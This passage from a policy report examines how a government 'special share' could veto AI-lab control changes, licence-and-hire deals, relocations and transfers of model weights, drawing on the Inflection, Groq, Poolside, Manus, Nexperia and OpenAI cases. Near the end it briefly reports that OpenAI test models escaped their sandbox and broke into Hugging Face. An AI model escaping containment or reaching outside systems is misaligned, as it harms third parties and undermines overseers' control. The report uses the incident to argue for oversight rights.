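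Microsoft told the CMA that it had never wanted all of Inflection, because it already had a chatbot and had no use for Pi's users or brand. This is plausible, since the team was probably the most valuable thing Inflection had. The holder of a special share may therefore be unable to show that anyone meant to avoid a review, so the share's trigger should depend on what a deal does.

### Why the CMA treated the deal as a merger

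British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise means the activities of a business, or part of them, so a buyer can acquire one without acquiring a company. Buying "bare assets", such as equipment or staff available on the open market, does not count. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by acquiring the same people and technology separately, and whether any extra value arose because they had already worked together at Inflection.

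Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. Some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued. Inflection still owned its products and decided what to do with them.

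The CMA gave more weight to the result than to the form of the contracts. Microsoft had obtained a team that shared projects and know-how and could start work on its products immediately. AI technology goes out of date quickly unless skilled people keep developing it, so the CMA considered the team to be the core of the business. It concluded that acquiring the team would have made the deal a merger even without the licence or the computing clusters.

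The CMA still needed jurisdiction. Inflection's sales were too small to meet the turnover test, so the CMA used another test, which is met when the merged business supplies at least 25% of some product in Britain and the merger increases its share. It counted web visits to chatbots in February 2024 and treated OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's. On that measure the combined share was between 60% and 70%, of which Inflection contributed no more than 5%.

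On September 4, 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection, finding that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and put little competitive pressure on its rivals. The holder of a special share might have decided differently, because a chatbot's small market share is weak evidence of whether its developers could help a foreign laboratory build a dangerous model. The ruling also came more than five months after Microsoft announced the deal, far too late to reverse the transfer of the team's knowledge.

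The waiver may be the most useful part for someone drafting a special share. Microsoft would not make the job offers until Inflection had signed it. A government can't stop employees from resigning, but the right clause would have let it block Inflection from signing the waiver. Microsoft might then have dropped the plan, or hired the same people anyway and risked a lawsuit.

### Meta, Google and Nvidia

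In June 2025 Meta bought a minority stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder. In a letter to the two federal antitrust agencies, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cited a press report that put the deal at $14 billion. A minority stake falls below a majority threshold whatever its price. That summer Google licensed technology from Windsurf, which makes coding software, and hired its chief executive.

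Nvidia has made at least three such deals. In September 2025 it spent more than $900 million to hire the chief executive and other staff of the chip start-up Enfabrica and license its technology, according to Shibu (2025), in *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia*.

On December 24, 2025, Nvidia announced a much larger deal with Groq, which designs chips for running trained models. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president, and other employees moved to Nvidia. *NVIDIA Strikes $20 Billion Licensing Deal for Groq AI Technology* reported that Groq continued under its former finance chief. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) also gave the price as $20 billion and wrote that the deal appeared designed to escape antitrust scrutiny. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reported a lower figure from Nvidia's annual accounts, with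 $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year.

Nvidia described its deal with Groq to investors as a "non-exclusive licensing agreement", but its accountants seem to have treated Groq as an acquired business, much as the CMA treated Inflection. Nvidia's accounts record $2.5 billion of technology and $14.4 billion of goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any particular asset. American accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business.

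The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its licensing deal with Groq to avoid antitrust review and has sent the company a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department had announced no result by early December 2026. TNW's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains that the case may be hard to win because American antitrust law generally depends on a change in who controls a company, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

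Of the three deals, Nvidia's 2026 deal with Poolside most resembles one for a frontier developer, because Poolside trained its own models. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software Poolside used to build them, and to offer jobs to 109 Poolside staff. Poolside's chief executive had said that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on its model, so the offers could cover nearly all of them. The founders are staying, according to TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in Poolside, which was valued at $12 billion before the investment, and this should buy it a further 7.7%.

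A government veto of the Nvidia deal might have kept Poolside's team and software away from Nvidia, but Poolside would still have lacked the computing power to stay at the frontier. The company had told investors that it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips, but it missed the deadline and lost the cluster. A veto would also have denied its investors a $6 billion payout, and its engineers could have resigned anyway.

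### Following control through a chain of companies

A buyer can also take control of a developer by gaining control of companies that own its stock. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to detect this in Italy, where the government has a "golden power" to veto takeovers of strategic companies. It defines a person as controlling a company if that person and the companies they already control together own more than half of it. A computer applies the rule repeatedly, because each newly controlled company may own shares in others.

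In one example, company A owns 20% of a strategic company and company C owns 31%. A foreign buyer acquires 51% of A and then 90% of C, which gives it control of both stakes. The buyer now controls 51% of the strategic company, although that company's direct shareholders have not changed. Either purchase would have been harmless alone, so the government needs to block whichever comes second.

This rule still requires a majority holding somewhere in the chain. In practice, control often takes less because many small shareholders never vote. Suppose the strategic company is an AI developer, the buyer acquires 40% of A and 40% of C, and shareholders usually cast 75% of the possible votes at A's and C's meetings. The buyer casts 40 of every 75 votes, or 53%, so it can elect both boards. Those boards decide how A and C vote their combined 51% of the developer. The buyer can then control the developer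 even though no direct holding in the chain exceeds 40% and its indirect economic interest in the developer is only about 20% (40% of 51%).

Bellomarini and colleagues also treat a group of suspected allies as a single owner, to account for buyers who secretly work together. When a company's records are incomplete, they suggest assuming that the suspected buyer owns every share whose owner is unknown. That assumption would help an official decide whom to question, but it would be too harsh as a trigger for a veto, since it could stop a deal merely because records were missing.

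A consent requirement also doesn't cover an outsider's purchase of shares in A, because the developer takes no action. The charter would have to suspend the votes of any shares held through such a chain of ownership until the special share's holder consents, much as the old British golden shares in utilities capped each investor's votes.

### How much power a minority stake carries

The power of a 40% stake also depends on who owns the other 60%. Geronimo (2017), in *De Facto Control*, measures this with the Banzhaf index, a tool from game theory, and applies it to Philippine limits on foreign ownership. For each shareholder, Geronimo counts all the possible coalitions that would win with that shareholder's votes but lose without them. The shareholder's voting power is this count divided by the sum of the counts for all shareholders.

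In a company with one 40% shareholder and three 20% shareholders, where a motion needs a majority, the largest shareholder is critical to the majority in six coalitions, three with one partner and three with two. Each of the others is critical in two, so the total is twelve. The 40% shareholder therefore has half of the voting power, and each of the others has a sixth. If one person owned the other 60%, the 40% shareholder would have no voting power. If two people owned 30% each, each of the three shareholders would have a third.

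The index would be a poor legal trigger. It treats every coalition as equally likely, although a founder and a friendly investor may always vote together. A shareholder's score can also change when other people trade. In the example, the 40% shareholder's score would rise from a third to half if the two 30% owners sold to three buyers who each took 20%. A charter could hardly require consent for an increase that the shareholder did nothing to cause. Even with a 50% score, that shareholder would not have control, because the three smaller ones could outvote it together. The holder of a special share could better use the index to decide which minority stakes to examine.

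### Power to direct and effective transfer

Lawyers can apply a share-percentage test with near certainty. A lower threshold, such as the 25% used in British investment law, would cover more minority stakes but would still miss the Inflection deal, in which Microsoft needed no new shares.

A test based on power to direct the company covers more. British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice and legal control. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI from 2019, according to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*. The CMA found that Google had no such influence over Anthropic, in which it had invested. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA gave particular weight to the companies' computing and distribution agreements not being exclusive.

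A test based on power to direct would also cover an investor with strong consent rights or a chain of 40% stakes. It would probably not cover the Inflection deal, because Inflection still chose its own business plan after most of its team had left. To cover that deal, a charter needs a test of effective transfer, met when another company can now carry on a substantial part of the developer's work. Most of the factors this test should count appear in the CMA's reasoning: staff, licences and access to computing power.

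| Case | Majority of shares | Power to direct | Effective transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Missed | Probably missed | Caught |
| Nvidia and Groq | Missed | Probably missed | Caught |
| Nvidia and Poolside | Missed | Probably missed | Caught, if most of the 109 accept |
| Chain of 40% stakes | Missed | Caught | Missed, because no staff or technology move |
| Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI | Missed | Caught, if material influence is enough | Missed, unless enough technology moved with it |

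A charter could combine the tests. It could define a change of control as occurring when a person, counting its allies and every company it controls:

- can cast a majority of the votes that shareholders are likely to cast;
- can appoint most of the directors, or otherwise direct the developer's decisions on training, release or security;
- obtains, through one or more linked agreements with the developer, the staff, technology or computing capacity to carry on a substantial part of its work on models.

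The word "linked" matters because Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection consisted of several contracts, some of which would have looked unremarkable on their own. The charter could treat all agreements with the same buyer within twelve months as a single deal.

### Keeping ordinary business out

A broad definition could cover a lot of normal business activity. Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost one co-founder to Meta, while its own technology chief and another co-founder returned to OpenAI. It also signed a large computing contract with Nvidia. It grew from roughly 30 to 120 employees in about a year, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). If each departure and computing contract had needed a public official's consent, the company might have struggled to recruit or to get chips in time. A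 broad definition could also cover customer licences, since a bank that runs a model on its own servers has obtained some of the developer's technology.

Thresholds would exclude most of these cases. The charter might require consent only when the developer signs a licence, a waiver or a transfer of computing capacity with a company that is also hiring the developer's founder, chief executive or chief scientist, or at least a fifth of its research and engineering staff within a year. Inflection and Poolside would meet the staff threshold, assuming enough of Poolside's people accept offers. Groq and Enfabrica would meet the leadership threshold. The departures from Thinking Machines would need consent only if the company had also signed such an agreement with Meta or OpenAI.

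The one-fifth threshold is a judgement. A much lower figure would catch ordinary turnover in a small company, while a much higher one would let a buyer take most of a research group. A buyer could also stop just below any fixed figure, so the charter should name the leaders separately.

Safe harbours, which are categories of deal that never need consent, would give companies more certainty. The CMA's idea of bare assets is a good starting point, because it exempts what a buyer could get on the open market. The charter could exempt:

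- hiring individuals, if the developer receives no payment and waives no claims;
- customer licences that allow use of a model but do not hand over its weights, training code or methods;
- cloud contracts on ordinary terms, if the developer remains free to use other suppliers and the supplier gets no say over training or release.

A bank that runs the developer's model on its own servers would have the weights, so the customer exemption would not cover it. It would need consent under the change-of-control trigger only if it also hired the developer's team.

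A non-exclusive cloud contract deserves an exemption because the developer can take its work elsewhere, but a non-exclusive technology licence does not deserve one. A buyer that can use the technology and has hired the people who built it may not care who else holds a licence. Microsoft's licence from Inflection was non-exclusive, as were Nvidia's licences from Enfabrica, Groq and Poolside.

The size of the payment can help distinguish a customer from a buyer. The $6 billion fee that Poolside plans to pass on to its investors equals half its valuation before the new investment. A 2026 funding round valued what remained of Groq at $3.5 billion, about a fifth of what Nvidia had paid for the licence and staff. A charter could deny the safe harbour to any licence whose fee exceeds, say, a quarter of the developer's latest valuation.

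A determined buyer could avoid even a well-drafted trigger by acting without the developer's agreement. It could hire the team one by one, go without the licence and accept the risk of being sued over trade secrets. By the CMA's reasoning, the buyer might still have acquired the core of the business, but the holder of the special share would have no company decision to veto.

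## Manus and Nexperia: states acting against relocation and asset transfer

A company's staff and technology can also leave a country without a buyer hiring the staff away. In September 2025 the Netherlands put the chipmaker Nexperia under supervision because its chief executive appeared to be moving its technology abroad. In April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had left China for Singapore months before the sale. Neither government held a special share, so both had to rely on general laws.

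### How Manus left China

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In spring 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and reincorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

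Chinese officials took no public action until Meta had completed its purchase of Manus in late December for about $2 billion. On January 8, 2026, the commerce ministry said it and other departments would evaluate the deal (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, opened a security review. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the commission was concerned about possible data transfers and foreign ownership of services operating in China. On April 27, the commission published a one-line statement prohibiting the investment and requiring the parties to withdraw the deal (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

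By then Manus was a Singaporean company with an American owner, and its strongest remaining tie to China was its founders. In March officials had called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026). Other former Manus employees kept working in Meta's Singapore office. Manus also still had some assets in China, which Beijing gave the companies several weeks to restore to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*.

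Manus's code was a weaker tie to China. Engineers had presumably written much of it in Beijing and Wuhan, so China could have argued that taking it to Singapore was a technology export that needed a licence. But The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the order came from the office that reviews foreign investment, and the commission's statement did not mention code or export licences. Investment review was probably easier because officials only had to object to the buyer, whereas in an export case they would have had to show what technology had crossed the border nine months earlier.

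### Undoing the purchase

Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, pointed out that it was unclear how Meta could reverse a deal it had already completed. Meta had started building Manus's technology into its chatbots, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out the product, while Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*).

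On August 11 Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete data that some users had generated since December 29. The founders were back in charge by September, but the company's ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports talks about the Chinese technology group Tencent becoming its largest shareholder.

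As at Newport Wafer Fab, the order could not take back what the buyer had already learned. Manus was known for its agent rather than a frontier model, so the case doesn't show whether a government could get weights back. Even though both companies complied, the reversal took more than three months after the order.

A special share in Butterfly Effect would have given China a say in the company's relocation in summer 2025, when it still had offices, staff and code in the country. Refusing the move would have made it harder for the company to raise American money, and the founders could have resigned and started again in Singapore. China kept the founders from leaving in 2026 by restricting their travel, which the holder of a special share has no power to do.

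A relocation veto may also encourage founders to leave earlier. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the decision had a chilling effect on Chinese technology founders. A founder who expects the state to demand a special share once the company becomes valuable can incorporate abroad from the start. This concern applies less to an established American developer than to future start-ups.

### What the Dutch minister ordered

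Nexperia makes simple chips used by carmakers worldwide. It was once part of the Dutch company Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority of it in December 2019. Nexperia's ownership led to several disputes, including Britain's order that it sell Newport Wafer Fab. In late 2023 Nexperia approached the Dutch economics ministry to address security concerns about its ownership. It agreed to restructure and to protect its information, know-how and intellectual property, but the ministry later said Nexperia was not honouring the agreements, according to the law firm CMS.

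The minister, Vincent Karremans, gave parliament a timeline of what happened next (Karremans (2025), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*). On September 18, 2025, the ministry received its first reports that money, technology and intellectual property were moving to a foreign company outside the Nexperia group. Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, controlled and owned most of that company. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink the European factories and research sites once enough had moved. Karremans decided in principle to intervene on September 25 and issued an order on September 30.

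The order rested on the Goods Availability Act of 1952, and its main terms were:

- The minister could block decisions that might harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or continuity.
- Nexperia needed permission to relocate parts of the company or dismiss existing executives.
- The restrictions applied to Nexperia and 30 entities worldwide, and covered their assets, intellectual property, business and personnel.
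- Ordinary production and exports could continue, and in fact had to.
- The order would last for at most one year.

The second term comes from Nexperia and the third from Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*. Karremans denied taking control of Nexperia. In a letter of November 19, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he described the state as a supervisor that could review decisions and stop harmful ones.

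For a year, the minister was to have much the same power as the holder of a special share, but over a much wider range of decisions. Nexperia could not easily tell which decisions needed permission, because almost any large decision can affect a company's continuity. The order was also secret at first. In an October letter from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, the minister explained that he confirmed the order only after others had disclosed it on October 12.

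### The court and the chief executive

On October 1, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate the business. The court provisionally suspended Zhang within two days of the minister's order. After a hearing on October 6 and 7, it suspended him for the duration of the proceedings, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

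The minister could block the company's decisions, and the court went further by changing who made them. Wingtech still owned the shares but no longer had a majority of the votes. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care, and it saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* adds that the minister's order played no part in the decision.

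Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025. According to Just Auto, it objected to the state's role in the case and to the first measures, which the judges had imposed in a single day without hearing from Wingtech. Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal* reports that an advocate-general, an independent adviser to the court, has recommended letting five of the Enterprise Chamber's rulings stand. The Supreme Court does not have to follow that advice.

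The directors mattered because they knew what was happening inside the company and had the right to go to court. The holder of a special share would need informants like them. A charter could require directors to tell the holder about any planned transfer of weights or research abroad, and protect directors who do so from dismissal.

### China's response

On October 4, four days after the order, China required Nexperia's Chinese sites to get a licence before supplying customers. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them. The Malaysian and Philippine plants kept delivering, but uncertainty and long waits for Chinese licences left customers short of chips, and some had to stop production. Honda shut a factory in Mexico that makes its HR-V model, according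 to The Washington Times (2025).

The United States and China announced on November 1 that they had agreed on how to restart exports, and companies began to receive exemptions. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days. He wrote that China appeared to be granting licences and that a suspension would help the talks. He also relied on the court's measures, which stayed in place. Nexperia still had to tell him when it moved means of production or knowledge between its sites.

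China may have been responding to more than the minister's order, so the order's effect is hard to isolate. The court had suspended Zhang in the same week, and on September 29 the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by a business on its restricted list, a rule that threatened Nexperia through Wingtech. Karremans says he acted without instructions from any other country, but Beijing may not have believed him.

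### The company after the order

Nexperia's Chinese operations remained split from its European and Southeast Asian ones after the order was suspended, and the court said the split had severely disrupted production. The Chinese unit lost its supply of European wafers but began mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers less than eleven months later, its top executive said (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). The rest of the company has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and its revenue grew again in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026).

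Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan in May 2026, seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and the equipment maker ITEC, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Nexperia has sued Wingtech, Zhang and others in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). A Dutch court has also granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

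On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), citing Wingtech, puts most of the fines at €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

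The dispute has also hurt Wingtech. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 fell 93% to 2.1 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Revenue presumably fell in part because Wingtech could no longer count Nexperia's sales as its own.

The court-appointed officials running Nexperia now plan to ask investors whether they would buy a stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed letting it keep Nexperia's Chinese units while outside investors took control of the rest. The officials deny preparing to divide Nexperia but say Wingtech already controls the Chinese units in practice.

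The Dutch intervention therefore seems to have kept the European factories in Europe but led to a loss of control over the Chinese ones. Karremans argues that without the intervention, Nexperia would soon have had no wafer production left in Europe. That is plausible if the reported plans were real, but the court's investigation has not yet established what happened.

### What a relocation trigger should cover

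A clause limited to a company's legal seat would not have covered most of what happened in these cases. Nexperia kept its headquarters in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, throughout. A veto over changes of control would not have helped either, because Wingtech already owned the company.

| Step | Veto over moving the legal seat | Veto over moving the seat, research or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly Effect re-incorporates in Singapore | Caught | Caught |
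| Manus closes its Chinese offices | Missed | Caught |
| Nexperia's technology moves to the chief executive's own company | Missed | Caught |
| Nexperia closes or shrinks its European research sites | Missed | Caught |
| Engineers resign and move abroad | Missed | Missed |

According to the minister, Nexperia's European sites were to close only after enough knowledge had moved. A veto over closures would therefore have let the government keep the buildings, but only after the valuable knowledge had left. An AI developer could follow the same sequence by copying its weights and training code to a foreign laboratory, building up a team there and closing the original laboratory a year later.

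The relocation trigger should therefore apply to the first of these steps. It could require consent before the developer:

- moves its legal seat, headquarters or main research operations abroad, or puts a foreign parent company above itself;
- closes a main research site, or moves a fifth or more of its research and engineering staff abroad within a year;
- transfers weights, training code or patents to a foreign company in its own group, or to any company that one of its directors or officers owns.

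The one-fifth figure matches the threshold for licence-and-hire deals and is equally a matter of judgement. The developer could still open a sales office in Tokyo or hire a few researchers in Zurich without asking permission. The rule about companies owned by directors and officers comes from the Nexperia case. It should apply even when the recipient is in the same country, because the recipient would not be bound by the share and could later move the technology abroad.

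The duty that Karremans kept after suspending his order is a good model for smaller moves within the group. The developer would have to report these moves but would not need consent for them. The holder could then see a relocation happening gradually over several months.

### Why weights are harder to hold than factories

Moving a chip business takes time, even when its intellectual property is in foreign hands. Nexperia's Chinese unit already had factories, staff and customers when it lost its wafer supply, yet it needed most of a year to start mass production with new wafers. During that time a government can investigate, go to court and negotiate.

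If Nexperia had been an AI developer, the twelve days between the first reports and the Dutch government's order would have been long enough to copy all its model weights. An order against moving assets might not have covered the copying, since the originals would have stayed in the Netherlands. The charter should therefore restrict copying weights and giving others access to them, as well as moving them.

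Legal remedies are also weaker once a copy is abroad. A Delaware court could declare an unauthorised transfer void, but a foreign court might disagree, just as courts in Amsterdam and Dongguan have issued conflicting orders about Nexperia. Fines put pressure on a parent company with assets within the court's reach, but they do little against a recipient with none there. This is another reason to require technical controls on copying.

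### When another state retaliates

Karremans told members of the Dutch lower house that he had considered various scenarios beforehand and had designed the order not to affect normal production. The order itself did not disrupt production, but China's export controls did. Careful drafting alone cannot limit the effects of a veto if another country controls something the company needs.

A frontier developer may need chips and data centres in several countries. Suppose the US government refused to let a developer move its research to a country that already hosted some of its computing. That country's government could cut the developer off from those machines and might try to seize any copy of the weights stored on them. The special share's holder should therefore know in advance where the developer's suppliers, machines and copies of its weights are. The charter could require the company to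 report this every year.

A special share might provoke less retaliation than an emergency order, because a foreign investor would know about the veto before buying. But that advance notice would probably not have satisfied China if the Dutch government had used such a share to restrict a large Chinese company. Retaliation can also make a company's future a subject of trade negotiations. The United States and China made the agreement that restarted Nexperia's exports, although both the company and the order were Dutch.

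### Emergency powers and rights agreed in advance

The Dutch government acted quickly under the 1952 Act but then had to spend weeks explaining why the Act applied. The Act lets a minister give orders to keep goods available "in preparation for emergency situations". Members of the Tweede Kamer (2025) asked which emergency had justified its use, and others asked what objective criteria the minister had applied and whether he had known he might need a court to enforce the order. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs answered that the Act was the only suitable and proportionate measure of those it had examined.

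A government might find such a law even harder to use against an AI developer. It would have to argue that model weights are goods and that a shortage is likely, even though copying the weights leaves the original in place. A special share would narrow the dispute. If the charter required the government's consent to transfer technology to a company owned by the chief executive, the government would only have to show that a transfer was planned or had taken place.

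But a government can use an emergency law against a company that never agreed to a special share, and the Netherlands had no such share in Nexperia. Its best chance to get one was probably in late 2023, when Nexperia approached the ministry and was willing to make commitments. The ministry could have asked Nexperia to put those commitments in its charter. Wingtech would still have had to agree, and perhaps the Chinese government too. Some of the solutions discussed in 2025 needed the Chinese government's approval, and the ministry had been talking to Chinese officials about them since July.

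## OpenAI: adding a state veto to nonprofit control

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got commitments into OpenAI's charter, which the Dutch ministry never managed with Nexperia. OpenAI wanted them not to object to a change in its structure. A nonprofit foundation, rather than either state, holds the vetoes they secured. A federal special share would therefore give the government powers similar to those the foundation already has.

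### What the foundation holds

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Its first restructuring proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from the two states, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls it.

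At the recapitalisation, the foundation received 26% of the company's equity, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and the rights to further shares at $26.8 billion.

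The foundation's control comes from a separate class, the Class N common stock. This stock gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The California Department of Justice (2025) set out the other Class N rights in a memorandum of understanding with the foundation. The company needs the foundation's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
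- change the mission stated in its charter;
- agree to a "deemed liquidation event" (a venture capital term that usually covers mergers and sales of most of a company) or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes on directors, with exceptions for Class B shares;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise".

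Apart from the power over directors, this is very close to a special share. The last item includes the words Warner's preferred shareholders lacked, and "or otherwise" should also cover a conversion like Trade Desk's.

Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the change, warns that investors could use this power against directors who care too much about the mission. That would be hard if the foundation opposed it. Microsoft received 27% of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). On those figures, and if two-thirds means two-thirds of all votes, investors would need Microsoft's votes and about 84% of the shares not held by Microsoft or the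 foundation. Later fundraising has probably changed these shareholdings somewhat.

Microsoft's contracts matter more to a state than its votes. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. A new charter veto would not cancel these contracts, but it could require the state's consent before OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights or let Microsoft pass the technology to others.

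### The committee that can halt a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt the model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings and receives the information the company's directors get.

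The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. On other questions, they follow the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* points out that this rule lets directors choose profit over purpose.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had caused other delays by asking for more data. But the committee's right to approve the company's safety decisions rests on a contract that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders can't tell which decisions it covers.

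In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, and a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes.

A federal veto over releases would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's remit also covers development. Federal drafters could likewise cover a narrow group of tests, such as those of hacking ability on models above a set threshold. Requiring consent for each test would slow the company badly, so the drafters might instead require notice of the tests and immediate reports of any escape.

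### How close the two states came to a special share

California and Delaware have no vote in OpenAI and no right to refuse consent. California gets at least 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a headquarters move out of California. Delaware gets similar notice of all of these except the headquarters move. The states can use that time to persuade the foundation or go to court.

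| Decision | Foundation | Attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control | Must approve mergers and sales; a licence-and-hire deal may escape | Notice |
| Transfer of weights abroad | Must approve a sale of material assets; the safety committee may be able to block other transfers | No specific right |
| Release of a dangerous model | The safety committee can halt it | No notice of individual releases |
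| Relocation | No express veto | California gets notice before the foundation consents |

California must be notified before the foundation consents to moving the headquarters, but such a move isn't among the six decisions that need the foundation's approval. If the company's board moved the headquarters without asking the foundation, the notice requirement might not apply. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". The memorandum makes that commitment subject to the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. The commitment also covers only the headquarters, so OpenAI could keep its head office in San Francisco and move most of its research elsewhere.

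The states do have good access to information. Senior company executives must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and some of the foundation's directors must be available twice a year. California can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review a proposed transaction. If a notice omits material facts, the 21-day period doesn't start. A federal holder would want all of these rights. It could also copy Kolter's position and send an observer to board meetings. The observer would learn of plans early without owing a director's duties to shareholders.

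### Enforcement and expiry

The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under California's memorandum. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach and does not void a transaction if the foundation fails to give notice. California would have to persuade a judge to stop the transaction or order some other remedy.

Both attorneys general also have powers that don't depend on the 2025 deal. California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. But they would have to prove that the directors had failed in their duties, which is much harder than refusing consent.

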